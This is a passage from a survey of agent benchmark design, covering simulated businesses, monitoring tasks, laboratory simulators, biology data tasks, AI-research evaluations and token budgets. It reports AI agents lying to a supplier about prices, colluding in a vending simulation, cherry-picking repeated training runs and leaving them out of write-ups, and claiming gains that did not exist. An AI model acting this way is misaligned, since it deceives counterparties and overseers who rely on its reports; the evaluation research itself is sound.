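| 2 | 14.1% | 0.28 | 35 |
| 3 | 9.4% | 0.28 | 28 |
| 4 | 7.0% | 0.28 | 22 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 0.28 | 18 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with sustaining their reasoning and memory, not with individual rules. The table only partly supports this. Even with only one rule to find, GLM-4.5 missed it in about two-thirds of runs. With five letters, it also gathered less evidence about each. Because the letters' rules are independent, adding letters lengthens the task mostly by repeating the same kind of problem. A fairer test of length would require the same amount of evidence per letter at every grid size.

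### Feedback from a simulated user

Real clients usually comment on a first attempt, so AgencyBench includes a simulated user, played by Claude 4 Sonnet. If an agent's work meets less than 60% of a task's criteria, the simulated user lists the criteria it failed, with reasons, and the agent tries again. Li and colleagues, who published the results in July 2026, report pass rates with up to one round of feedback and with up to two.

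| Model | Average score | Pass rate, one round | Pass rate, two rounds | Hours per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 28.1% | 53.1% | 0.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 47.7% | 15.6% | 28.1% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | 28.1% | 37.5% | 0.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.4% | 21.9% | 40.6% | 0.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44.3% | 25.0% | 31.3% | 0.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 38.6% | 28.1% | 37.5% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 34.2% | 6.3% | 25.0% | 1.2 |
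| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.6% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 27.0% | 3.1% | 9.4% | 1.4 |

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.6 have the same pass rate after one round of feedback, but GPT-5.2 gains far more than the other two from a second round, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gains nothing from it. Simulating a user therefore lets a benchmark measure how well an agent uses criticism, which isn't possible with a fixed brief. All these models date from 2025, and they typically took about an hour or less per scenario.

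Li and colleagues checked the simulated user on 50 runs. Four experts wrote their own explanations of what was wrong, and four others rated how well the simulated user's comments agreed with those explanations, giving an average of 4.69 out of 5. The comments were therefore accurate, but they may not resemble a real client's. Few clients work from a complete checklist, and an agent's job is easier when it is told exactly which grading criteria it failed than when it is told only "this doesn't feel right".

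### Live services and simulated time

A vending machine takes a year to run for a year, so Vending-Bench uses a simulated clock. In the first version, each tool call moved the clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning. Most runs took five to ten real hours. The price of this speed is that the builders have to invent everything that happens in the meantime. Backlund and Petersson calculated each product's daily sales roughly as

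sales = base sales × price effect × season and weekday × weather × variety

plus some random noise. GPT-4o chose the base sales, a normal price and the *price elasticity*, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above normal reduces sales by about 20%.

When the agent emailed a real wholesaler's address, the environment searched the web for facts about the company, and GPT-4o wrote a reply based on them. The replies were realistic, but companies change their products and websites, so two models tested months apart may have received replies based on different facts. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment on release.

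In Vending-Bench 2, the agent runs a vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine's location and tries to end with as much money in the bank as possible. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge, send the wrong goods, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent can write notes and set reminders. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but a run ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The first version stopped after 2,000 messages, so agents reached different dates, and it counted unsold stock towards the score.

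The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard with the results it added on 24 September in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Rank | Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| 2 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| 5 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
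| 8 | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |

The ranking changes quickly. At the start of August, Claude Opus 5 ranked first, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Small differences mean little because each average comes from only five or six runs. Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Claude Opus 5, far more than its $245 lead over Claude Opus 4.7. An agent that did nothing would use up its $500 in 250 days, so Grok 4.3's average of $35 was hardly better than not trading.

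A bank balance also doesn't show how an agent made its money. Andon Labs found that the best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and got good prices, but they got some of those prices by lying. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the false price, so the simulation rewarded the lie.

In Andon Labs' later *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up businesses and run them with real money and real customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Real customers make the test more realistic than simulated ones do, but nobody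 can repeat the same 77 hours with another model, and it is hard to tell skill from luck in a business with four sales or fewer. Even a skilled owner may also need more than three days to make a new business profitable.

### Tasks that consist mostly of waiting

In most benchmarks, nothing important happens until the agent acts, but in SentinelBench events occur on a timetable. Its ten environments imitate well-known kinds of website, including email, a stock-trading site and a music service. One task is to watch a list of popular songs and "like" a new one whose lyrics mention the subway. OSWorld 2.0 also has messages that arrive partway through a task, but in SentinelBench the waiting is the main difficulty.

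The benchmark represents work that can take hours, but its runs last ten minutes by default, and a speed setting can stretch them to any length. In 38 passive tasks, the agent only has to watch and report. In 42 active ones, it has to do something, such as open messages or apply for jobs. In the remaining 20, the event the agent is watching for never happens, and the agent succeeds by continuing to watch until the end. Without these, an agent could pass nearly all the passive tasks by always reporting success just before time ran out.

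A passive task can run for a long time with few actions. To report when a share reaches $520, an agent only has to open the page, wait and send a message, whether the price takes a minute or six hours to get there. Maldaner and colleagues compared two ways of waiting. With the *sleep* tool, the agent pauses for a chosen time and then looks at the page again. With the *wait_for* tool, ordinary software checks the page every second and calls the model only when the page changes. The table gives results for GPT-5.4.

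| Maximum length and tool | Tasks passed | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, *wait_for* | 75% | $0.23 |
| 10 minutes, *sleep* | 68% | $1.17 |
| 40 minutes, *wait_for* | 69% | $0.48 |
| 40 minutes, *sleep* | 56% | $4.65 |

In the ten-minute runs, the agent made a median of 6 tool calls with *wait_for* and 19.5 with *sleep*. Most of the extra calls rechecked the page, because the agent tended to pause for only a few seconds or not at all when using *sleep*. In most of the longer runs that failed with *sleep*, the agent gave up before the event happened.

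GPT-4o passed 46% of tasks overall with *sleep*, but the breakdown by type shows that about 20 of its 46 successes were tasks in which nothing happened. It passed only 14% of the active tasks. SentinelBench also doesn't test whether an agent can catch a brief opportunity, such as buying a share during a short dip in its price. Maldaner and colleagues write in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* that its events leave lasting changes, so a slow agent can still pass.

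### Resetting the environment and closing shortcuts

Every run has to start from the same state. In SentinelBench, the server loads the initial database and the timetable of events. It starts the clock only when the agent opens its first page, so that a slow browser doesn't use up the agent's time. When the agent reports that it has finished, or time runs out, the server cancels the remaining events and checks the database. It then restores the original data for the next task.

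If an environment isn't fully reset, an agent can find answers in the leftover data. In KernelBench, models write fast code for graphics processors. According to Zhu and colleagues, the benchmark left the correct results in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them without doing the calculation. They recommend clearing all leftover data between tasks and keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them.

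Agents can take some shortcuts without access to the answers. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers. A few requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the correct response is to refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Running a do-nothing agent is therefore an easy check for any benchmark. Another easy check is to delete one step from a successful run. If the run still passes, agents can skip that step. Maldaner and colleagues automated a version of this check by confirming that each active task fails without the required actions.

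### Proving that a task can be solved

The best way to prove that a task is possible is to produce a solution that passes. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing an *oracle solver*, a program that has the answer built in and completes the task. If the oracle fails, the fault is in the environment or the grading. An oracle doesn't prove that the instructions are clear, though, because it doesn't use them. To test the instructions, someone who doesn't know the answer has to try the task using only what the agent gets.

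Maldaner and colleagues used both approaches. Automated checks confirmed that an agent would fail each passive task if it reported too early and pass if it reported after the event. The team then read every set of instructions, tried most of the tasks in a browser and examined the records of failed runs. In one task, the agent had to raise the alarm if anyone mentioned a failure of the payment system. Some messages that were meant to be unrelated described errors on the checkout page, which a payment failure could easily have caused, so the team replaced them. They also repaired a search page that didn't display properly when there were no results.

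Faults like these limit every model's score. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 90%, and the best models will seem to stop improving as they approach that figure. A task that looks easy but that strong and weak models all fail may be faulty. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for such tasks in trial runs, and for agents that pass only the hard tasks, which may mean that the hard tasks contain shortcuts. Neither pattern proves a fault, so someone still has to read the records of the runs.

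Vending-Bench has no pass mark, so a solution can't establish the perfect score. Backlund and Petersson instead had one person play the first version for five hours. The player finished with $844 in cash and inventory, so the business could make a profit. One person's result can't establish how much profit was possible, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged more, at $2,218.

### Answers in the training data

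Publishing a benchmark helps other researchers check it, but the text may end up in the training data of later models. The *UltraHorizon* paper prints the hidden rules of Mystery Grid and the genetics laboratory in its appendix. A model that had memorized them could submit the right answers without running any experiments. A high score from an agent whose actions could not have revealed the rules would be a sign of this. Using new rules for each run would prevent it, and comparing scores on the published and new rules would show how much memorization had helped.

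Remembering a benchmark may also lower a model's score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported in November that Andon Labs had found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test and recalled from the original paper that every product had a price elasticity, a normal price and base sales. The agent took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. Its suspicions may not fully explain the result, since the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 had also done badly, with an average of $5,422. A version of the benchmark with an unfamiliar kind of shop and an unpublished model of demand would help to show how much of the poor result came from recognising the test.

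## Turning an experimental procedure into a test

A benchmark builder can turn a school laboratory experiment into an interactive task or into written questions, which are much easier to mark. Going through one experiment stage by stage makes it easier to see which parts the written questions would miss.

### A worked example: reaction rate and temperature

An effervescent vitamin tablet fizzes faster in warm water than in cold. To find out how the rate depends on temperature, a student drops identical tablets into equal amounts of water at five temperatures and times each one until the fizzing stops. The amount of tablet is always the same, so the average rate is proportional to 1/t, where t is the time. Chemists usually describe the effect of temperature with the Arrhenius equation:

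k = A e^(−E/RT)

Here k is the rate, A is a constant, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. E is the *activation energy*, which measures how strongly the rate depends on temperature. Comparing times at two temperatures eliminates A:

E = R ln(t₁/t₂) / (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

Suppose the tablets take 88, 60, 42 and 30 seconds at 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C. These times give an activation energy of about 26 kilojoules per mole, and the equation then predicts 22 seconds at 50 °C. The student measures 30 seconds because the water, which was at 50 °C in the jug, cooled to 40 °C when the student poured it into a cold glass. A student who doesn't notice this and calculates the activation energy from the readings at 20 and "50" °C will get 18 kilojoules per mole instead of 26.

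| Stage | What a written quiz could test | What only carrying it out could test |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Naming the quantities that must stay the same | Choosing temperatures with twelve tablets and an hour, and changing the plan after the first readings |
| Set-up | Explaining why the glass should be warm | Getting the water in the glass to 50 °C |
| Measurement | Reading a thermometer in a photograph | Judging the end of the fizzing in the same way every time |
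| Noticing a fault | Picking the odd value from a list of times | Doubting a reading that nobody has pointed out, and finding the cause |
| Repeating | Saying why repeats are useful | Deciding which readings deserve the last three tablets |
| Concluding | Calculating E from given times | Deciding whether one's own readings support any value of E |

Faults are especially hard to put into a quiz, because asking which reading is wrong reveals that one of them is. In the experiment, the student also has to consider whether the tablet was slow because the water had cooled, because the tablet was damp, or because the reaction really stops speeding up above 40 °C. A thermometer in the glass would test the first explanation, and a tablet from a new tube would test the second. A quiz can ask for such a test, but it can't show whether the student would have thought one was necessary.

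To make this a benchmark task, a builder would state the goal, supply the equipment and leave out the method. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedLab*, built 35 experiments of this kind in a simulated laboratory. The hidden quantities change from run to run, so an agent can't recall the answers. The error in each reported quantity is divided by its tolerance, and the largest result is the run's score:

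e = max (error / tolerance)

A run succeeds if e is at most 1 and the run passes several other checks. For example, every reading the agent cites must come from an instrument it used in that run. With a tolerance of 3 kilojoules per mole, the student's answer of 18 would give an e of about 2.7 and fail.

### Four kinds of test

The same experiment can become four kinds of test, which differ mainly in where the results come from.

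| Kind of test | Source of the results | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a protocol | The question supplies them | Responding to one's own results |
| Simulated laboratory | A program calculates them or looks them up | Faults that the builder didn't include |
| Experiment done wholly on a computer | The experiment itself, or data from an earlier one | Handling materials and instruments |
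| Physical laboratory | Real instruments | Large numbers of runs from an identical starting point |

Models are already good at writing protocols. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent that turns a scientist's request into a protocol for an automated laboratory. In three simulated laboratories, its first attempt at a protocol succeeded 97% of the time. But even a fully correct protocol for the tablet experiment would not stop the water from cooling in the glass.

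In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu (2026) measured how well a written plan predicts what an agent does. They had Claude Opus 5.5 write a plan before each simulated experiment and checked whether it contained the task's key decisions. When the plan included a decision in full, the agent earned 87% of the available score for it. When the plan omitted a decision entirely, the agent still earned 62%. Marking the plans alone would therefore have missed many good decisions that the agent made only once it had some results.

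Failure to follow the plan explains little of the difference between plans and runs, which Wan and Zhu call a "knowing-doing gap". The agent lost marks on 11 decisions that it had planned in full. It carried out nine of these as planned, but lost marks when reading its results or writing the report. In the tablet experiment, this would be like taking the right readings and then drawing the wrong conclusion from them.

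### Simulated laboratories

ScienceWorld and DiscoveryWorld are early examples of simulated laboratories. According to *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), ScienceWorld uses elementary science experiments that an agent performs through text, while DiscoveryWorld is a virtual laboratory with simulated tools for biology, chemistry and physics. Gao and colleagues point out that an experiment in such environments is only a text command, so the agent doesn't have to physically handle anything. The command "heat the water to 50 °C" would work unless the builder had programmed in a complication such as cold glass.

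Newer simulated laboratories try to make parts of the work more realistic. TwinLab-Bench focuses on making the readings realistic. Its 52 tasks come from the records of real laboratories, including open notebooks, raw instrument files and published papers. Wan and Zhu cut off each record at a certain point. The agent gets what the laboratory knew by then, and the agent's report is compared with what the laboratory later found.

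The tested agent describes each experiment in ordinary language, and a second agent acts as the laboratory. If the real laboratory did that experiment, the second agent looks up the result. If not, it runs a program that Wan and Zhu fitted to the laboratory's data. The program can estimate results for settings similar to those tested. Each experiment uses part of a budget, counted in units such as laboratory days, and some materials can't be replaced.

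Wan and Zhu repeated requests that the real laboratories had made and compared the readings with the record. Their laboratory agent's readings departed from the record 2% of the time, compared with 41% for a language model given only the task description. For three tasks, they also hid some recorded measurements and rebuilt the programs without them. The median error was 0.74% for settings between known ones and 2.47% for settings outside their range. These tests support the laboratory's readings for experiments close to the recorded ones, but not for very different experiments.

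Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 40.2. The other agents scored between 5.4 and 31.7. Replaying a route taken from each laboratory's record scored 97.8, so the tasks can be solved. A run scores zero if it falls short on any of the task's core points, so an average of 45 doesn't mean that the agent did 45% of the work correctly.

The scores appear to come from experiments rather than memory. Claude Opus 5.5 and a DeepSeek model passed no tasks when they had no budget for experiments. Wan and Zhu also changed the hidden facts of some tasks without changing the starting documents. In eight of the ten altered cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion matched the new facts.

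Of the 16 runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on tasks that needed experiments, 12 failed because of a decision about the experiments. The most common error, made in seven runs, was accepting an explanation without testing it. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters gave readings about 30% too low. The agent checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never checked the one-microlitre transfer, which delivered only about 70% of the sample.

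TwinLab-Bench leaves out handling equipment, which is a large part of EmbodiedLab. In EmbodiedLab, an agent controls a simulated robot arm and sees the lab bench through three cameras. The experiments cover mechanics, electricity, optics, heat and chemistry, and include measuring gravity with a pendulum. In 30 tasks the agent has to determine a quantity or set up the apparatus to a specification, and in the other five it has to build or tune something to work as well as possible, such as a bridge that carries a heavy load.

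Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 41.4% of the tasks, the highest rate among seven agents. Four of the others succeeded in fewer than 9%. Gao and colleagues recorded how far each run got using six milestones, which for the 30 measuring tasks are:

1. The robot acts on the apparatus.
2. The apparatus is ready for a measurement.
3. The agent takes a valid reading.
4. It has enough valid readings.
5. It reports an accurate result.
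6. It puts the bench back in order.

The milestones correspond roughly to the stages of the tablet experiment, so they help show which stage went wrong. In about half of their failed runs (49% to 56%), the strongest agents collected enough readings but ended with an inaccurate result or an incomplete experiment. Weaker agents mostly failed earlier. Ready-made skills for grasping and moving objects raised the weaker agents' success rates by 10 to 27 points, but none caught up with the strongest agent.

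Gao and colleagues also tested handling and planning separately on five tasks. Three agents' success rates rose from at most 20% to at least 70% when the environment carried out every operation for them. Telling the agents which method to use didn't raise any of their rates. This suggests that the agents mostly knew what to do on these tasks but couldn't do it with the robot arm. Agents had a different weakness on the five tasks that asked for the best possible result. In 80% of those runs, they measured at most one design, so they had no measurements of different designs to compare.

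Other simulators cover narrower parts of laboratory work. In *LabOSBench* (2026), agents operate eight simulated instruments through on-screen controls. Strong models complete many of its 96 subtasks but struggle to adjust an instrument in response to feedback and to finish long procedures. *Labference* (2026) tests whether a laboratory robot's next choice depends on what actually happened, for example after it has failed to put an object in the right place.

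In *ChemDeduce* (2026), an agent requests experiments to identify an unknown substance and receives written observations and videos. Two chemistry professors reviewed runs for 40 substances and found that the videos matched the requested procedures. This kind of review can show that results are plausible, but TwinLab-Bench's readings can also be compared with measurements.

*ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a simulator because only a simulator can change a single hidden law or material property while keeping the instructions, the actions and the random numbers the same. A tester could make two versions of the tablet experiment that differ only in activation energy. An agent that reported 26 for both would probably be reciting a remembered value. Qiu and colleagues have shown that the environment can replay runs exactly, but they haven't yet used it to compare models.

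### scBench-Long: conclusions from raw biological data

Some experiments can be done entirely on a computer, and in others much of the work begins after the measurements are complete. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can draw the right conclusions from raw or nearly raw data about individual cells, which usually record how active each gene is in each cell. The agent can choose any analysis but can't collect more cells. This is like being given somebody else's notebook from the tablet experiment, so the benchmark mostly tests noticing problems and drawing conclusions.

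The benchmark has 21 tasks based on five published studies, which cover immune cells in skin cancer, gene regulation in immune cells, embryos that contain both human and monkey cells, the effect of age on lung tumours in mice, and lungs damaged by COVID-19. An agent gets the data, some background and a short scientific question, but no method. Diks and colleagues, who work at the data company LatchBio, used a published claim only if they could reproduce it from the data the agent would receive.

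The agent submits its answer in a fixed form, using a controlled list of terms for things such as cell types, genes and the direction of an effect. A program then marks the answer right or wrong. This keeps marking consistent and lets the agent reach the answer by any route, but the program will reject a valid conclusion that the builders didn't expect. The wrong options include conclusions that an analyst might reach by a common shortcut. An earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, *scBench* (2026), instead has 394 problems taken from routine steps of this kind of analysis.

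Diks and colleagues tested 17 combinations of a model and a harness, with three attempts at each task. Only 125 of the 1,068 completed runs (11.7%) gave the right answer. The table shows some of the results. PI is a harness that works with models from several companies, while Claude Code and Codex come from Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively.

| Model and harness | Runs passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all three times |
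|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 16 of 63 | 8 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, PI | 14 of 63 | 8 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, PI | 13 of 63 | 8 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, PI | 11 of 63 | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 10 of 63 | 6 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| GPT-5.5, PI | 10 of 63 | 6 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| GPT-5.4, PI | 6 of 63 | 6 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 2 of 63 | 1 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

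The best result, 16 passes in 63 runs, is a rate of 25.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.3% to 37.3%. This interval is probably too narrow, because its calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but they share 21 tasks and only five sets of studies. The order of the top few combinations therefore means little. All the models are from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the newest ones would do.

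The tasks varied a lot in difficulty. No run passed five of them, while 26 of 51 runs passed the easiest. Failed runs had often completed much of the analysis, earning an average of 58.7% from model judges that gave partial credit for intermediate steps. Their errors came mainly from interpreting the results:

- *Relying on familiar biology.* In one task, Diks and colleagues swapped two labels in the data and left the measurements unchanged. Many agents changed the result back to what a biologist would normally expect, or followed the data only part of the way.
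- *Treating the largest number as the most important.* In a task about signals between cells, agents often named the most frequent type of signal as dominant. No type was clearly dominant once the analysis took account of direction and of how many signals of each type the reference database listed. Only 2 of 50 runs passed.
- *Turning an association into a cause.* One task compared tumour cells that were attached to immune cells with tumour cells that were not. The attached cells had different gene activity, but the data came from a single moment after the cells had met. They couldn't show whether contact had caused the difference, and no combination of model and harness passed.
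- *Using one kind of evidence when the task needed two.* Agents often chose genes by their activity alone, although data on which stretches of DNA were accessible didn't support the choice.

The third error resembles the untested explanations in TwinLab-Bench, except that an agent there could have run another experiment. In scBench-Long, the right answer was that the data were inconclusive.

The harness also affected the results. GPT-5.4 passed 6 runs with PI and 2 with Codex. GPT-5.5 passed 10 with each harness, but on different tasks. LatchBio's blog post *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* reports that open-source harnesses with fewer tools tended to make runs quicker and cheaper.

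### AI research as an experimental task

AI research is one of the few scientific fields in which an agent can run the whole experiment on a computer. It can train a model, measure the result and try again without a robot or a technician.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI evaluation in which AI agents try to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training on text. Epoch AI compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access.

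On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after accounting for the slowdown and counting only the part of the method that followed the task's rules. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although the agent claimed it did.

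Both agents could set up and run training experiments, but they reported their results misleadingly. When progress stalled, they repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would produce a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. If a method has no effect and its scores vary randomly along a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The student with the tablets would do the same by timing ten and reporting only the fastest.

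Owen and Bye also report results for newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, which suggests that the agents had trouble implementing the idea, not just inventing it. The evaluation covers only one invention, though, and it was published because it worked, so many human projects would also fall short of it.

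In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set agents a less well-defined task. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the work. One question was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data that a model for tables was built for. The human results weren't public, so the agents couldn't look them up.

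Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 for calls to the model and additional money for computing. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. On the conference's six-point scale, the authors gave the persona paper a 2 ("reject") and the other paper a 1 ("strong reject").

The agents did all the engineering well. They reviewed large amounts of literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to do things such as help with a bug in the harness, extend a deadline and ask for more readable papers. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own.

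The research fell short mainly because the agents gave up on their best ideas too early. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and moved on to safer ideas. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, a grader of the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and then concluded that no such signal could work. It would be a similar mistake to test the tablets only at 20 and 22 °C and report that temperature has no effect.

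The agents didn't correct these errors after getting feedback. They could ask other AI systems for reviews, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The reviews raised many of the same objections as the human graders but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed new data or a different approach. They also left more than half of their money for model calls unspent. Similarly, in TwinLab-Bench, 13 of Claude Opus 5.5's 21 failed runs ended with more than a tenth of the budget left.

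Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts by the agents to hide or misrepresent results. The two studies used different models and tasks. InnovationEval had a score to beat, which may have given its agents more reason to repeat lucky runs, but neither study tested this explanation.

The study can't give a reliable failure rate because it used only two questions and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders may also have preferred their own approaches. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness reproduced almost all the weaknesses, so these probably aren't specific to one model or harness. Newer models may still do better.

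### Physical laboratories

In a physical laboratory, nobody has to program the results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in different environments, describes systems that connect language models to real laboratory equipment. One of them, ChemCrow, gave a model 18 chemistry tools, which the model used to plan and carry out selected syntheses within a workflow designed by experts. This showed that the system could work, but a few selected successes don't show how often it does.

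A 2025 evaluation in *Nature Communications*, which the same review discusses, came closer to a benchmark. It tested agents on designing, operating and analysing experiments. Models that answered questions about the field well weren't reliably good at the laboratory work. This is the most direct evidence here that question-answering tests can't replace experimental ones, though the models tested are now more than a year old. The review also takes the study as evidence that agents' ability to run complete workflows is improving faster than their ability to follow instructions.

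*LabEvolver* (2026) describes an agent that plans and runs real laboratory workflows, replans when the state of the laboratory changes, and turns finished experiments into skills it can use later. The paper reports better planning and safer execution across real experiments. However, LabEvolver is a system for laboratory work, not a common set of tasks for comparing models.

Robot handling remains a weakness outside simulation too. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested nine general-purpose models on six tasks with real robot arms. The models could control the arms, but not precisely or efficiently enough to finish within a practical number of actions. Performance doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The tasks were general, not laboratory procedures, so the results are limited evidence of whether a robot could time a tablet.

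Real laboratories are also hard to use for fair comparisons. Qiu and colleagues note that experiments use up materials and instrument time and are hard to restart from exactly the same state. If one agent gets fresh tablets and another gets damp ones, their results may differ because of the tablets. A benchmark would need to randomise such conditions and repeat the runs, which soon becomes expensive.

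A real measurement doesn't check the whole conclusion either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an experiment can confirm a result without confirming the agent's explanation of it. The tablet did take 30 seconds in the "50 °C" water, but an agent that attributed this to the tablet's chemistry would be wrong, and only a further experiment would reveal the mistake.

### Agents acting alone and people with help

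A person can replace the robot and carry out the model's instructions by hand. This avoids the problem of getting a robot to handle objects, but the person may correct the model without meaning to. A technician told to pour hot water into a glass might warm the glass first out of habit, and the model would get credit for a step it left out. To test the model fairly, the person has to follow the instructions literally and record every departure from them.

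Trials of people who use a model as an assistant answer another question. They measure how much the model adds to what people could do without it:

benefit = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose that 60% of students with an AI model measure the activation energy correctly, compared with 50% of students without one. The benefit is 10 percentage points. Measuring it requires a comparison group of similar people, chosen at random to work without the model. The result can't replace a score for the model working alone, because the two can differ in either direction. The model might score zero alone because it can't handle glassware, or it might do the whole experiment alone and still not help an experienced chemist.

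## Setting the time limit, the token budget and the harness

A student who has ten minutes for the tablet experiment will usually get a worse result than an equally skilled student who has an hour. Agents also do worse when an evaluator sets too low a limit on their hours, steps, spending or *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Long tasks use many tokens because the harness resends the agent's history to the model at every step. If an agent calls the model 200 times and the history averages 100,000 tokens, the model reads 20 million tokens, even if it writes only a few hundred thousand.

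### Scores at different token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must find hidden text on a practice system. It used to allow 2.5 million tokens per exercise. In 2026 it tried budgets of up to 50 million, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the effect.

An evaluator doesn't need new runs for every budget. It is enough to run each task with a large budget and record when each run first succeeds:

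score at budget b = runs that succeeded within b tokens / all runs

If three of five runs succeed, after 1, 4 and 30 million tokens, the score is 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 60% with a budget of 50 million.

AISI used success rates at each budget to estimate time horizons for an 80% chance of success, instead of the 50% that METR uses. At the frontier, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the larger budget also made progress look faster. The trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

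Small token budgets lower scores most on long tasks. AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own exercises, and found that the tokens needed rose with the time a skilled person would take. *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An agent that fails such a task with a budget of 2.5 million tokens may have failed because it ran out of tokens.

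This relationship is hard to turn into a rule for setting budgets. AISI describes it as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1. If tokens grow as human time raised to that power, a task 60 times as long needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens. But AISI's rounded examples, thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's, rise much faster.

Low-budget scores estimated from long runs may also be inaccurate. In a July post on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) points out that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget, as a person would with a day instead of a week. An agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might skip some checks and finish sooner. This could explain part of the gap between AISI's two estimates, although METR says nobody knows how large the effect is.

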